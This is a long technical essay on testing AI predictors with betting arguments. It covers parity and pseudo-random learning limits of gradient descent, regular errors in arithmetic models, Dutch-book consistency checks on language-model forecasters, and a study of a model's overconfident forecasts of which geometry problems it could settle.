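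Suppose there are 1,000 conjectures of the form "every whole number has property P", of which 600 are true and 400 are false. A computer search finds counterexamples to 300 of the false ones, while mathematicians prove 100 of the true ones. Of the 400 decided conjectures, 25% are true, so a predictor that can't tell the true ones from the false ones will minimise its loss by pricing each at 0.25. But 500 of the 600 open conjectures are true, so a trader who buys a share in each makes an average of about 0.58 a share, even though the predictor is perfectly calibrated on every conjecture that anyone can check. Waiting for mathematicians to settle more conjectures would give a better test, but the next ones they settle may again be the easier ones.

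## Patterns a trader can find and gradient descent cannot

A short program can sometimes find a pattern that gradient descent misses, even when the network is large enough to represent it. The standard example is parity. A tester secretly chooses some of the n positions in a string of bits. The statement about each string is "an odd number of the bits in the chosen positions are 1". The predictor and the trader both see the string and learn whether the statement was true for earlier strings.

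If the tester has chosen at least one position, the statement is true for exactly half of all strings, so a price of 0.5 is calibrated. A trader who reads only some of the chosen positions cannot expect to profit against this price, because the unread positions are equally likely to make the total odd or even.

### Recovering the hidden positions

Suppose the strings have four bits. Let s₁ be 1 if the tester chose the first position and 0 otherwise, and define s₂, s₃ and s₄ in the same way. Each solved case gives the trader an equation in arithmetic modulo 2, where 1 + 1 = 0:

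| String | Statement | Equation |
|---|---|---|
| 1100 | true | s₁ + s₂ = 1 |
| 1010 | false | s₁ + s₃ = 0 |
| 0111 | false | s₂ + s₃ + s₄ = 0 |
| 1111 | true | s₁ + s₂ + s₃ + s₄ = 1 |

Adding the last two equations leaves s₁ = 1. The first equation then gives s₂ = 0, the second gives s₃ = 1, and the third gives s₄ = 1, so the tester chose positions 1, 3 and 4. If the next string is 0011, it has two 1s in those positions, so the statement is false and the trader sells a share at 0.50 and never has to pay out. If the next string is 0010, the statement is true and the trader buys. The trader gains 0.50 on every share from then on.

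This method, called Gaussian elimination, takes about n³ steps. Exactly n random strings often leave some positions undetermined, but with ten extra strings the chance of this is below one in a thousand. For 30-bit strings, 40 solved cases are therefore almost always enough to pick out the right subset from more than a billion.

### Why the gradient carries so little information

Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017), in *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, trained a network to predict the parity of a subset of its input bits. Its hidden layer had ten units for each input bit, enough to represent the parity of any subset. After the same amount of training, the network did worse on longer strings, and at around 30 bits it did no better than chance.

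One reason is that a nearly correct subset predicts no better than an entirely wrong one. Any two different subsets give the same answer on exactly half of all strings, even if they differ in only one position. A rule that uses 14 of the 15 chosen positions is therefore no more accurate than a coin toss.

The gradient itself shows the problem more precisely. Let h(x) be 1 if the statement about string x is true and −1 if it is false, let p(x) be the network's output, and let the loss be half the squared error. For a single weight, let g(x) be the rate at which the output changes as that weight increases. The gradient of the average loss for that weight is

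E[(p(x) − h(x)) g(x)] = E[p(x) g(x)] − E[h(x) g(x)]

Only the last term depends on the hidden subset, and it measures the correlation between g and the parity function h. The 2ⁿ possible parity functions are uncorrelated with each other, so the squares of g's correlations with them add up to at most E[g(x)²], and their average over subsets is at most E[g(x)²]/2ⁿ. Summing over all the weights gives the bound that Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove. The variance of the gradient across the possible subsets is at most G²/2ⁿ, where G² is an upper limit on the sum of E[g(x)²] over the weights.

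For 30 bits, the part of the gradient that distinguishes one subset from another is typically no larger than G/32,768. Training estimates the gradient from a batch of B examples, which adds a random error of roughly G/√B. Reducing that error to G/32,768 would take a batch of about a billion examples.

This bound holds for every architecture but depends on the number of possible subsets. *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (Abbe and Sandon, 2020) proves that noisy gradient descent with polynomial resources can learn the parity of k random positions only if k stays fixed as the number of bits grows. With 30 bits, there are 4,060 subsets of three positions but about 30 million subsets of ten. *Learning to Reason with Neural Networks* (Abbe, Bengio and colleagues, 2022) suggests more generally that gradient descent favours low-degree rules, which add up contributions from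 small groups of bits. The parity of many bits is uncorrelated with any such rule.

### Networks built to learn parity

These arguments don't prove that every form of gradient descent fails. Stochastic gradient descent updates the weights after a single example or a small batch, instead of averaging over all possible strings. *Provable limitations of deep learning* (2018) points out that the right algorithm could reconstruct the hidden subset from the gradients on a list of random examples.

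Abbe and Sandon proved that if some polynomial-time algorithm can learn a family of functions from examples, then a polynomial-size network can learn it almost as accurately through stochastic gradient descent on one example at a time. They design the network and its starting weights so that the updates carry out the steps of the algorithm. This works because the gradient from a single example can preserve details that averaging over all examples would mix together.

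Even a specially designed network fails to learn parity if it trains on the average gradient with a little random noise. Abbe and Sandon consider runs of fewer than 2^(n/10) steps, with similar limits on the learning rate and the size of the gradients. Even if the noise is exponentially small, the network's accuracy stays within 2^(−n/10) of chance. Adding noise that small to the answers would almost never flip one, so it wouldn't affect Gaussian elimination.

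A network trained by gradient descent can therefore learn parity if its starting weights are arranged to store examples and solve equations. Ordinary networks start from random weights instead. Abbe and Sandon also prove that single-example training fails on parity when the starting weights and the updates contain enough random noise. They acknowledge that there may be no practical reason to use their construction, since anyone who knows which algorithm to build into the network could run it directly.

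### When 0.5 is the right price

A trader can lose the advantage on parity if the tester flips a random tenth of the answers. Elimination treats every answer as exact, so one flipped answer can ruin the solution. With 30 bits, the trader can keep choosing 30 random cases until all their answers are correct, which has about a 4% chance each time. With 300 bits, the chance is about 2 in 100 trillion. Abbe and Sandon note that noisy answers can make parity hard for every algorithm. In that case, a price near 0.5 no longer reflects a weakness of gradient descent.

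Cryptographers rely on problems that they believe are hard for everyone. A cryptographic generator expands a short secret key into a long stream of bits. As far as anyone knows, no fast program without the key can distinguish this stream from coin tosses, so the right price for "the next bit is 1" is 0.5. A logical inductor's prices also approach the frequency of 1s on sequences that no fast trader can predict.

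Many everyday random number generators produce numbers that only look random. *(How) Can Transformers Predict Pseudo-Random Numbers?* (2025) studies the simplest type, which multiplies the last number by a constant a, adds a constant c and keeps the remainder on division by a modulus m. *Learning Pseudorandom Numbers with Transformers* (Tao and Barkeshli, 2025) tests a harder type, which also scrambles the bits of each number before releasing it. NumPy, a widely used Python library for numerical work, uses a generator of this harder type by default.

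Tao and Barkeshli trained one transformer (the type of network behind most language models) on several kinds of generator, each with a 16-bit hidden state and 8-bit outputs. After seeing 512 outputs of a new sequence, the model predicted the next one with more than 90% accuracy, compared with 1 in 256 for guessing. The test sequences used values of a and c that were not in the training data. Another model, which saw only the top bit of each number from a simpler generator, reached 95% accuracy by the 256th bit. At that accuracy, a trader betting on the model's guesses at a fixed price of 0.5 would make 0.45 a share on average.

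Training probably succeeds here because the pattern, unlike parity, can be learned in easier pieces. When m is a power of two, the lowest bit of the hidden state repeats every two steps, the next every four, and so on. Accuracy jumps as the sequence passes powers of two, which suggests that the models use these shorter cycles, although Tao and Barkeshli did not work out exactly how.

The task also gets harder quickly as m grows. To reach 90% accuracy, a model needed a number of outputs equal to half the square root of m, which rose from 128 at m = 2¹⁶ to 1,024 at m = 2²². At m = 2²⁰ and above, training stalled within the available budget unless the researchers started from a model trained on a smaller modulus and mixed in easier sequences. If the same rule held for NumPy's 128-bit state, a model would need about 9 × 10¹⁸ outputs.

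### Errors regular enough to bet on

Models can also make errors that follow simple rules. In *Transformers know more than they can tell*, Charton and Narayanan (2025) trained 56 transformers to compute the "long Collatz step", one for each number base from 2 to 57, on about 300 million random examples each. The Collatz sequence halves even numbers and replaces an odd number n with (3n + 1)/2. A long step starts from an odd number, applies the odd rule until the result is even, then halves until the result is odd again. Starting from 7, it goes through 11, 17 and 26 and ends at 13.

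Accuracy ranged from 99.7% in bases 24 and 32 to 25% in base 3. Each model got almost every answer right when the input's last few binary digits matched certain patterns, and almost every answer wrong otherwise. The base-11 model, for example, was at least 96% accurate on numbers that leave a remainder of 1, 9 or 11 when divided by 16, and less than 1% accurate on all other odd numbers.

Suppose this model assigned each of its answers a 0.37 probability of being right, which is its overall accuracy. It would be calibrated, but a trader who checked the remainder could make about 0.46 a share. The experiments measured only whether the model's answers were right, so its actual probabilities might be better than a constant 0.37.

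The wrong answers are also predictable. Models working in odd bases often do the arithmetic correctly but stop halving too soon, which makes the answer too large by a factor of 2, 4 or 8. In base 27, 71.4% of answers were right and another 21.6% were off by a power of two. Since the correct answer is always odd, halving each answer until it is odd fixes these errors and raises the accuracy to 93%. A trader who knows this can make a sure profit by selling shares in any even answer priced above 0.

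A trader has less to gain from betting against the best models on random questions. The base-24 model failed on every test number whose binary form ended in eleven or more 1s, but only one odd number in 1,024 ends this way. The weakness therefore matters mainly if the trader can choose the questions.

The way researchers pose a task affects which patterns models learn. Charton and Narayanan also trained models to predict only how many times to apply each of the two rules. The odd-base models never got beyond always answering "once and once", which is right 25% of the time, even though this task looks easier than calculating the full answer.

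In *Studying number theory with deep learning*, Lowry-Duda (2025) found another regular weakness when he trained transformers to recognise squarefree numbers, which aren't divisible by the square of any prime. The models were given only each number's remainders on division by the first 100 primes. They were right 70.64% of the time, compared with 60.79% for always answering "squarefree".

Most of this improvement comes from a simple rule. About 81% of odd numbers are squarefree, but only about 41% of even numbers are. If a predictor uses these frequencies as prices, a trader can check whether each even number is divisible by 4. If it is, it can't be squarefree, so the trader sells. Otherwise, its chance of being squarefree rises to 81%, so the trader buys. Either way, the trader makes about 0.41 a share on average. Also checking divisibility by other small squares would give an accuracy of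 about 96.7%.

The 100 remainders are enough to reconstruct every number in the experiment. But the models Lowry-Duda trained to work out just the remainder on division by 4 did poorly.

### The Möbius function

Lowry-Duda's other target, the Möbius function, is 0 for numbers that aren't squarefree. For squarefree numbers it is 1 if the number of prime factors is even and −1 if it is odd. The models were right 50.98% of the time, compared with about 39% for always answering 0. The whole gain came from recognising numbers that aren't squarefree, and the models could not distinguish 1 from −1.

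*On (not) learning the Möbius function* (Pozdnyakov, 2026) proves a related limit for fully connected networks trained by noisy gradient descent. The network receives a number's remainders on division by many primes, and the number of training steps and the precision are both polynomial in the number of primes. As the number of primes grows, the probability that the network beats the constant answer 0 by a useful margin shrinks faster than any inverse power of that number. As with parity, the proof depends on the target having almost no correlation with a large family of functions. The symmetry in this proof comes from the random starting weights, rather than from a random choice of subset as it did for parity. The theorem doesn't cover ordinary transformers trained by stochastic gradient descent, although Pozdnyakov expects them to fail too.

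Whether a trader can do better depends on the size of the numbers. Lowry-Duda's numbers go up to 10¹³, so a trader can factor each one by trying the primes up to about 3.2 million. If the predictor prices "the number of prime factors is even" at 0.5 for every squarefree number, the trader gains 0.50 a share. For numbers with hundreds of digits, nobody knows a method much better than factoring, which can take far too long. A price of 0.5 may then be right against every fast trader. Lowry-Duda has openly challenged others to train a model that distinguishes 1 from −1 with more than 51% accuracy, using inputs that a program can calculate quickly.

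### Computing before answering

A model that reasons or runs code before giving a price can do the elimination itself. Singhal, Malach and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-ERM*, compared gradient training with a search for programs, using 200 labelled examples for each task. They trained a transformer from scratch on the examples. For the search, they showed half the examples to OpenAI's GPT-5, asked it for up to five candidate programs on most tasks, and used the other half to choose the best one. The results for inputs of 100 bits or digits were:

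| Task | Trained transformer | Program search |
|---|---|---|
| Parity of 3 hidden positions | 49.7% | 100% |
| Parity of 10 hidden positions | 50.3% | 100% |
| Recognising primes | 90.3% | 100% |
| Recognising primes when every composite ends in 1, 3, 7 or 9 | 58.8% | 100% |
| Parity task based on SHA-256 | 49.8% | 50.1% |

The transformer's 90.3% on primes comes largely from the last digit, and most of its advantage disappears when the composites have the same last digits as large primes. On the parity problem with ten hidden positions, a smaller transformer stayed near chance even with more data (100,000 examples).

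SHA-256 is a standard cryptographic function designed to make its output look unrelated to its input. Its definition is public, so a trader who knew the answers came from it could calculate them. The search had to identify the rule from examples and failed.

Singhal and colleagues also put all 200 examples in the prompts of other pretrained language models and asked for the next answer directly. On parity, these models stayed near chance. By contrast, in its written reasoning on a ten-position problem, GPT-5 started with simple guesses, then tried linear algebra modulo 2 and found the exact rule. GPT-5 was also trained by gradient descent, but it could apply a general method to the examples it was given instead of learning this particular subset through weight updates.

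The limit on learning parity therefore applies to direct prediction, where a network must learn the hidden rule in its weights and give a price without further calculation. If the predictor can run code, its parity prices should move to 0 or 1, which removes the trader's gain. The comparison doesn't show how much of GPT-5's advantage comes from this extra calculation, because GPT-5 was also trained on far more data, which probably included explanations of parity problems and primality tests. Its success on these tasks is weak evidence that it could find a pattern no textbook describes.

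## Tests of consistency across related questions

A Dutch book is a set of bets that makes money whichever statements are true, so a tester can look for one without an answer key. By contrast, a trader who beats a price of 0.5 on parity first has to work out which statements are true. The tester only has to ask a model for the probabilities of several logically linked statements and solve for the best set of bets. This works even for questions that nobody can answer yet.

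Almost all tests of this kind on language models use forecasts or everyday facts. Nobody seems to have published a betting test on mathematical statements, so the results are only indirect evidence about mathematics.

### Betting without an answer key

Andrews and Sarkar asked models about a stock's return on the next trading day, measured in standard deviations. In one case, a model's answers allowed the following trades:

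| Event | Price | Trade |
|---|---|---|
| Return from −1 to 0 | 0.4000 | buy 1/3 of a share |
| Return from 0 to 1 | 0.3833 | buy 1/3 of a share |
| Return from −1 to 1 | 0.8167 | sell 1/3 of a share |

The events are related in the same way as A, B and C in the pi example. The first two cost 0.7833 together and the third costs 0.8167, so the trader gains 0.0334/3, or about 0.011 per unit of stake, whatever the stock does.

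The tester asks each question in a new session, so the model can't adjust its answer to match earlier ones. Andrews and Sarkar chose this format because related questions often come from different users.

The tester does need to know how the statements are related. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026), which proposed scoring language models with the linear program, uses events whose relations follow from how they are defined. For example, if a return must fall in one of four ranges, the ranges can be combined into 16 events. Leaving out the impossible event (none of the ranges) and the certain one (all four) gives 14 events, and the tester knows every relation between them.

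### Sporting records and English weather

The general approach comes from Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr's *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023). They looked for groups of answers that can't all be right. For instance, a world record in the 100 metres can't get slower, but GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 sometimes predicted worse sporting records for later years than for earlier ones.

In *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, Zhu and Griffiths (2024) tested four models on 24 pairs of events about English weather and world politics. For any events A and B, the probability of A plus the probability of "B and not A" equals the probability of "A or B". The models' answers systematically violated equations like this one, with larger errors when one side had more terms than the other. The errors decreased with model size.

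Zhu and Griffiths suggest that the stated probabilities are coherent ones pulled towards 0.5. Suppose a model has a coherent probability θ for each event but states 0.8θ + 0.1. The extra 0.1 then appears twice on the side of the equation with two terms and once on the other side. A trader who sells the two shares on the first side and buys the one on the second makes 0.10, or 0.033 per unit of stake. The stated probabilities of an event and its negation still sum to exactly 1, so a tester who checked only negations would miss the problem. Zhu and Griffiths acknowledge that random noise in the judgments would produce much the same pattern.

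### A profit measured in log loss

*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) used ten checks and scored them all in the same unit. Its trader deals with a logarithmic market maker, a prediction-market program whose prices traders can move. A trader who moves the price of a statement from f to p gains ln(p/f) if the statement is true and ln((1 − p)/(1 − f)) if it is false. Either way, the gain equals the reduction in log loss from replacing f with p.

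The inconsistency score is the most that the trader can guarantee by moving all the prices in a linked group. For a statement priced at f and its negation priced at g, it is

−2 ln(√(f(1 − g)) + √((1 − f)g))

At prices of 0.50 for a statement and 0.60 for its negation, the score is about 0.010. The trader moves the prices to about 0.449 and 0.551, which sum to 1. If the statement is true, the trader loses 0.1065 on the first move and gains 0.1166 on the second. If it is false, the trader gains 0.0962 on the first and loses 0.0861 on the second. The total log loss falls by about 0.010 in both cases.

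The logarithmic score gives more weight to errors near 0 and 1 than the sure profit per unit of stake does. Prices of 0.50 and 0.60 add up to 0.10 more than 1, and prices of 0.89 and 0.01 add up to 0.10 less than 1, so both pairs allow a sure profit of 0.05. The logarithmic score is 0.010 for the first pair and 0.057 for the second.

Paleka and colleagues built forecasters from eight language models, some with step-by-step reasoning and some without. They counted a check as failed if its inconsistency score was at least 0.01, roughly the score for assigning a probability of 0.50 to a statement and 0.60 to its negation. OpenAI's o1-mini, one of the better reasoning models of 2024, failed more than half of the negation checks. It also failed more than half of the paraphrase checks, which only require assigning the same probability to two wordings of one question.

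The researchers then compared inconsistency with Brier scores on questions that had already resolved. Some of the questions came from prediction websites and others from news articles. A positive correlation means that less consistent forecasters were also less accurate:

| Check | What the prices should satisfy | Correlation, prediction sites | Correlation, news |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | P and "not P" sum to 1 | 0.60 | −0.36 |
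| Paraphrase | Both wordings cost the same | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| Implication | If P implies Q, P costs at most as much as Q | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| Conditional | P times "Q, given P" equals "P and Q" | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| All ten checks | | 0.62 | 0.49 |

A second measure of inconsistency, based on standard deviations, gave higher overall correlations of 0.85 and 0.66. But part of the correlation exists because better models do better at most things. A model's error rate on MMLU, a general knowledge exam, had correlations of 0.55 and 0.38 with its Brier score on the same two sets of questions. The overall trading score was therefore only slightly more informative than an exam unrelated to forecasting. The conditional check was much more informative, although choosing the best of ten checks after seeing the results probably exaggerates its advantage.

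These correlations compare whole models, but *Latent Coherence* (2026) provides some evidence about individual questions. It tested seven frontier models on the law of total probability, which requires the price of P to equal the average of its prices given Q and given "not Q", weighted by the probabilities of Q and "not Q". Coherence varied about 4.5-fold between models. Persistent incoherence was specific to particular items and was a sign that the model's answers to those items were wrong.

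Making a forecaster more consistent doesn't necessarily make it more accurate. Paleka and colleagues built a system that generates questions related to the one a user asks, gets a price for each from GPT-4o-mini, and returns the trader's corrected price for the original question. The system became more consistent on the checks used to correct it, but not reliably on other checks, and its forecasts didn't reliably become more accurate.

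This is compatible with the theorem of Predd and colleagues, which covers only the group's total score. In the example above, the trader lowers the statement's price from 0.50 to 0.449, which makes it less accurate if the statement is true. The negation's price improves by more, but the system never returns that price to the user.

### Fifteen models and a hundred stock-days

Andrews and Sarkar used all the relations within a fixed set of events instead of a list of separate checks. They chose 50 trading dates between August and December 2025 and two stocks on each, giving 100 "stock-days". They gave a model the stock's previous 60 daily returns, but not the company's name, and asked for the probability of each of 14 events about the next day's return, using a separate session for each event. Across all their experiments, they collected 365,100 answers from 15 models.

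The average sure profit ranged from 0.0021 per unit of stake for GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, to 0.1994 for Mistral Small 3.2. A tester could make the same profits from an event and its complement if their prices summed to 1.004 and 1.40, respectively. Mistral's answers were only somewhat more coherent than those of a program that made no forecast and answered 0.5 to all 14 questions. Such a program would allow a sure profit of 0.25, because the four ranges would cost 2.00 in total and exactly one of them pays.

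Even GPT-OSS-120B was measurably incoherent. Its answers allowed a profit of at least 0.001 on 48 of the 100 stock-days and at least 0.01 on six. The models gave their answers to four decimal places, so rounding can account for a profit of at most 0.00005.

The models differed far less in accuracy, with Brier scores from 0.197 to 0.216, than in sure profit, which varied by a factor of almost 100. Of the 105 pairs of models, 101 had clearly different profits and 32 had clearly different Brier scores. The rankings by profit and by Brier score still mostly agreed, with a rank correlation of 0.91. Some models had training data from after the test dates, which may have affected their Brier scores.

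As in the pi example, mild incoherence reduces accuracy only slightly because the loss depends on a squared distance. If the sure profit is d, the nearest coherent prices lower the total squared error by at least d². This guarantees an improvement in the average Brier score over the 14 events of about 0.003 for Mistral and less than a millionth for GPT-OSS-120B, though the actual improvements could be larger.

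Questions that linked two stocks or two days made the answers less coherent. Andrews and Sarkar asked GPT-OSS-120B about two stocks at once and then added 16 joint events, such as both returns falling below −1. The average sure profit rose by 0.0024, more than the model's entire profit in the basic test.

The longer list of events could account for some of that rise, so the researchers also compared sets of equal size. Each set had four single events and four joint ones. In the "linked" sets, the four joint events added up to one of the single events, while in the "dispersed" sets they didn't. The linked sets allowed about 0.001 more profit for two stocks and 0.002 more for two days. The rise therefore comes at least partly from the relations between the questions.

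### Remarks, instructions and grouping

Small changes to the prompt also changed how coherent GPT-OSS-120B was. The researchers added remarks from the user, such as "I had coffee this morning, by the way," and most of them made the answers less coherent. Coherence fell most when the user said they felt optimistic, or when they said they knew little about forecasting but had a gut feeling that the probability was around 70%. Irrelevant details could raise the sure profit about tenfold.

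A small influence on each answer is enough to produce a rise of this size. Suppose the model's prices are coherent until the remark about 70% moves each one 5% of the way towards 0.70, a change of at most 0.035. The four ranges then cost 0.95 + 4 × 0.035 = 1.09 in total. A trader who sells all four makes 0.09/4, or about 0.023 per unit of stake, which is ten times the average in the basic test.

Telling the model how often past returns had fallen in each range made its answers more coherent. But instructing the model to count those returns itself and then apply judgement made its answers less coherent, as did adding a news headline about the company.

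Asking questions together helped most. Putting an event and its complement in the same prompt lowered the sure profit, while pairing events with weaker logical links raised it. Asking about all 14 events at once reduced the profit almost to the level that rounding would produce.

*From Prompts to Posteriors* found the same effect with questions about politics, technology and other news. It tested three models on 30 scenarios, ten for each of three rules of probability. When the models answered related questions in separate chats, almost every combination of model and rule allowed a Dutch book in more than half of the scenarios. When they answered the questions in the same chat, the rate fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one scenario in 30 for Gemma 4 31B.

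So these models can apply the rules of probability when they are given the related questions together. We can't tell from this whether the grouped prices are more accurate. It also doesn't protect someone who asks a single question, because the model still prices that question on its own.

Averaging repeated answers helped GPT-OSS-120B only a little, because 95% of its answers were identical in all five runs. Its incoherence was mostly stable, so a trader could learn the pattern and expect it to recur. The experiments on wording and grouping used only this model, which the researchers picked partly because it seemed unusually coherent in early trials. Less coherent models may respond differently.

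### A statement and its negation

Two papers from September 2026 show how much the result depends on where the price comes from. In *Beyond Calibration*, Li, He and Li (2026) used 160 items about short texts and medical research, each with three possible labels, exactly one of which applied. For each label, they asked separately whether it applied and whether it did not, which gave 480 pairs of questions.

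They read two prices from Qwen3.8-27B, an open language model, with its reasoning mode turned off: one from the first-token probabilities of "yes" and "no", and one that the model stated. They also tested Jev, a commercial model built to return probabilities instead of text. For a single pair, the sure profit per unit of stake is half the distance between the sum of the prices and 1:

| Source of the price | Average distance from 1 | Average sure profit | Below 0.5 for both | Above 0.5 for both |
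|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, first token | 0.293 | 0.15 | 196 pairs | 4 pairs |
| Qwen, stated | 0.122 | 0.06 | 10 pairs | 47 pairs |
| Jev | 0.064 | 0.03 | 1 pair | 31 pairs |

Reading the price differently more than halved Qwen's average error and reversed its usual direction. A trader would mostly buy both shares at the first-token prices, which tend to be too low, and sell both at the stated prices, which tend to be too high.

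Jev did best on negation but worse when all three labels were involved. Its prices for the three labels summed to 1.14 on average, so a trader who sold one share of each would make about 0.047 per unit of stake. Asking Jev all ten of an item's questions in a single request made no difference, so grouping doesn't help every system. The tests had no paraphrase control, so some of the errors may come from sensitivity to wording in general rather than a problem with negation.

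In *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints*, Richardson, Anderson and colleagues (2026) tested 12 models trained only to predict text, with up to 14 billion weights. They compared the probability of a word such as "dog" after "A golden retriever is a" and after the negated version. Because many words can follow either phrase, they first rescaled the probabilities to estimate whether "dog" was an acceptable continuation. A model passed an example if one rescaled probability was above 0.5 and the other was below it. The models passed between 16% and 23% of the examples.

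Larger models did worse on examples where one statement implied another. The smallest Gemma 3 model did better than chance on 80% of these examples, and the largest did so on 45%. Larger models also gave more probability to specific words such as "dog" relative to general ones such as "mammal".

These numbers are weak evidence about betting prices for truth. People write "a golden retriever is a dog" more often than "a golden retriever is a mammal", so a good predictor of text should give the first statement a higher probability, even though the second is at least as likely to be true. The rescaling is meant to correct for this but may not do so fully. The results do suggest that training on text alone doesn't make token probabilities behave like coherent prices.

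### What carries over to mathematics

The logical relations carry over to mathematics, where some of them are easier to check. Paleka and colleagues had to use another language model to confirm that one forecasting question was really the negation of another, because small differences in the resolution rules could break the link. A formal mathematical statement has an exact negation. Mathematics also has many known implications to test. For example, the twin prime conjecture implies that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by at most 6, so its price should be no higher than that of the weaker statement.

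Finding suitable questions is harder, because a model can often compute the answer. If it always computes the answer correctly, its prices are all 0 or 1 and allow no Dutch book, but the test has measured its arithmetic rather than how it handles uncertainty. Questions about remote digits of pi avoid this problem but may still be too easy, because a model only has to recognise that the ten possible digits are about equally likely. It can then work out coherent prices for every event about the digit by counting.

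A better subject might be a 300-digit number that a quick test has shown to be composite but that nobody has factored. It has two, three, four, or more than four prime factors, counting repeats. These four cases give the same 14 kinds of event as the stock returns. The cases aren't equally likely, and a model usually couldn't calculate which one is true. The tester wouldn't need to factor the number either.

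A model's prices can also conflict because it finds a proof in one session but not in another. Forecasts mostly avoid this kind of inconsistency, since no amount of thinking in one session would reveal, for example, tomorrow's stock return. Suppose a model proves a statement in one session and prices it at 0.99, but fails to find the proof in another session and prices the negation at 0.50. The tester can make a sure profit of 0.49/2 = 0.245 per unit of stake, although each price may be reasonable given the work done in that session. A tester in mathematics should therefore ask each question several times and record the sessions in which the model found an answer, to distinguish conflicts caused by uneven effort from those that occur even when the effort is the same.

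Chess is the closest tested case, since the rules fix the result of every position under perfect play. Fluri and colleagues studied Leela Chess Zero, a program that combines a neural network with a search through possible moves and plays far better than any human. It rates positions from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. When a player has only one legal move, making it can't change the result, so the ratings before and after should match. They differed by more than 0.05 in 6.3% of 400,000 positions and by more than 0.25 in 0.05% of them.

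Searching eight times as many positions cut the number of consistency failures by a factor of 3 to 6.6 but did not eliminate them. In a separate test, the researchers rotated and reflected boards without pawns, which also shouldn't change the result. A program that searched for failures found up to nine times as many as random sampling did. Mathematical predictors may likewise do much worse against a trader who chooses the questions.

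The other difficulty is that some relations between mathematical statements are unknown. Two conjectures may turn out to be equivalent, whereas the ranges of a stock return have no hidden connections. Since a newly proved relation can raise the sure profit but never lower it, any score in mathematics is a lower bound. A test that includes only simple relations, such as negation and "and", measures conflicts that the model could easily have detected, while adding deep theorems makes it also measure how much mathematics the model has learned.

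Some of the material for a mathematical test already exists. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), which describes the MathArena platform for evaluating language models, includes a test in which models try to prove false statements made by altering true ones. A judge records whether the model recognised that the statement was false. A tester could instead ask for the probabilities of the original and altered statements in separate sessions. If the two statements contradict each other, their probabilities should sum to at most 1.

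## Measured calibration on mathematical questions

A tester can catch inconsistent probabilities without knowing any answers, but can measure calibration only on statements that someone has settled. Such statements are easier to find now that language models prove and refute open conjectures, often with a proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. It is harder to determine which event a model's probability referred to.

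### Truth, settlement and self-prediction

Suppose a tester offers three shares in a conjecture. The first pays if the conjecture is true, the second if anyone proves or refutes it by the end of next year, and the third if a particular model does so by then. A mathematician who is almost sure the twin prime conjecture is true but expects no proof soon could reasonably price these at 0.99, 0.03 and 0.02.

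The prices constrain each other only loosely. "This model will settle it" should cost no more than "someone will settle it". Neither price limits the price of "the conjecture is true", because a conjecture can be settled by proof or refutation. Separate prices for proof and refutation are more informative. If "someone will prove it" costs 0.30 and "someone will refute it" costs 0.20, "the conjecture is true" should cost at least 0.30, because a proved conjecture is true, and at most 0.80, because a refuted one is false.

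Shares in whether an open conjecture will be settled by a deadline are easier to test than shares in whether it is true, because the first kind pay or expire at the deadline and the second kind may never do either.

### A model's forecasts of its own success

In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan and colleagues tested how well ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra could predict its own success on 100 geometry problems, each of which it rated itself at least 50% likely to settle. Half were obscure and half were fairly well known to specialists. The model made its forecasts on August 12, 2026, and worked on the problems until September 1, with web search, computer algebra and other instances of the model as reviewers. The researchers required a Lean proof for every success, although some of these proofs assume geometric facts that Lean's library doesn't yet contain.

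Eight of the 13 problems that the audit removed already had solutions when the model made its forecasts, and the model had wrongly listed five of those as open. Three more weren't clear true-or-false questions. The last two were missing a condition, so the model could answer the question as written without solving the intended problem.

The table covers the other 87. Its last column gives what a trader would have made by selling one share in "the model will settle this problem" at each stated probability.

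| Stated probability | Problems | Average stated | Settled by the model | Seller's gain per share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50–0.59 | 42 | 0.525 | 2 | 0.48 |
| 0.60–0.69 | 19 | 0.621 | 1 | 0.57 |
| 0.70–0.79 | 17 | 0.724 | 3 | 0.55 |
| 0.80–0.89 | 8 | 0.825 | 3 | 0.45 |
| 0.90 or more | 1 | 0.900 | 0 | 0.90 |
| All | 87 | 0.617 | 9 | 0.51 |

The seller takes in 53.67, pays out 9 and keeps 44.67. The seller loses 2.70 in total on the nine successes and makes 47.37 on the other 78 problems.

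The seller would have lost 33.33 if the model had settled all 87 problems, so this profit isn't a Dutch book. The prices are also consistent with each other, because the model could in principle have settled any combination of the problems, and a distribution that treats the 87 outcomes as independent reproduces every price.

Two of the problems show why it matters whether a forecast gives the probability that a statement is true or the probability that it will be settled. The model gave 0.80 to a statement about magnetic fields on large domains and 0.70 to the claim that certain magnetic Cheeger constants are positive. In the eventual proof, the second follows from the first. If these had been probabilities of truth, a trader who knew of that link could have sold a share in the first, bought a share in the second and kept at least 0.10. As probabilities of settlement, they allow no sure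 profit, because the model might have refuted the first and left the second open.

The 0.51 is better read as an estimate of average profit on problems this model would choose. If the outcomes were independent, a 95% confidence interval for the success rate would run from 5.5% to 18.5%, which would put the seller's expected gain between 0.43 and 0.56 a share. The real uncertainty is larger because five of the nine successes came from two groups of closely related problems.

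If a predictor is calibrated, 60% of the problems it prices at 0.60 succeed, and this remains true when only the highly priced problems are kept. The model's forecasts above 0.50 were therefore too high for the problems it considered. The selection rule leaves out forecasts below 0.50, so the study can't show how accurate those are or whether the model is overconfident on average. Suppose it had priced 100 problems at 0.60 and settled 10 of them, then priced another 900 at 0.05 and settled 95. Its average price would equal its success rate, yet a seller would make an average of 0.50 a share on the first 100.

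The forecasts may still help with choosing problems. Their AUROC was 0.714, compared with 0.5 for guessing. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen success had a higher stated probability than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half. The 17 problems given a probability of 0.75 or above included four successes, while the other 70 included five. But when the researchers resampled related problems as groups, using a slightly larger set of 92, the 95% interval for the AUROC ran from 0.407 to 0.906, so the ranking may be no better than chance.

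It also contributes little to the Brier score. Lowering every forecast by 0.513 would have cut the score from 0.351 to about 0.087. Forecasting 0.103, the overall success rate, for every problem would have given 0.093. Both corrections use hindsight, but they suggest that the forecasts' main fault was that they were too high overall.

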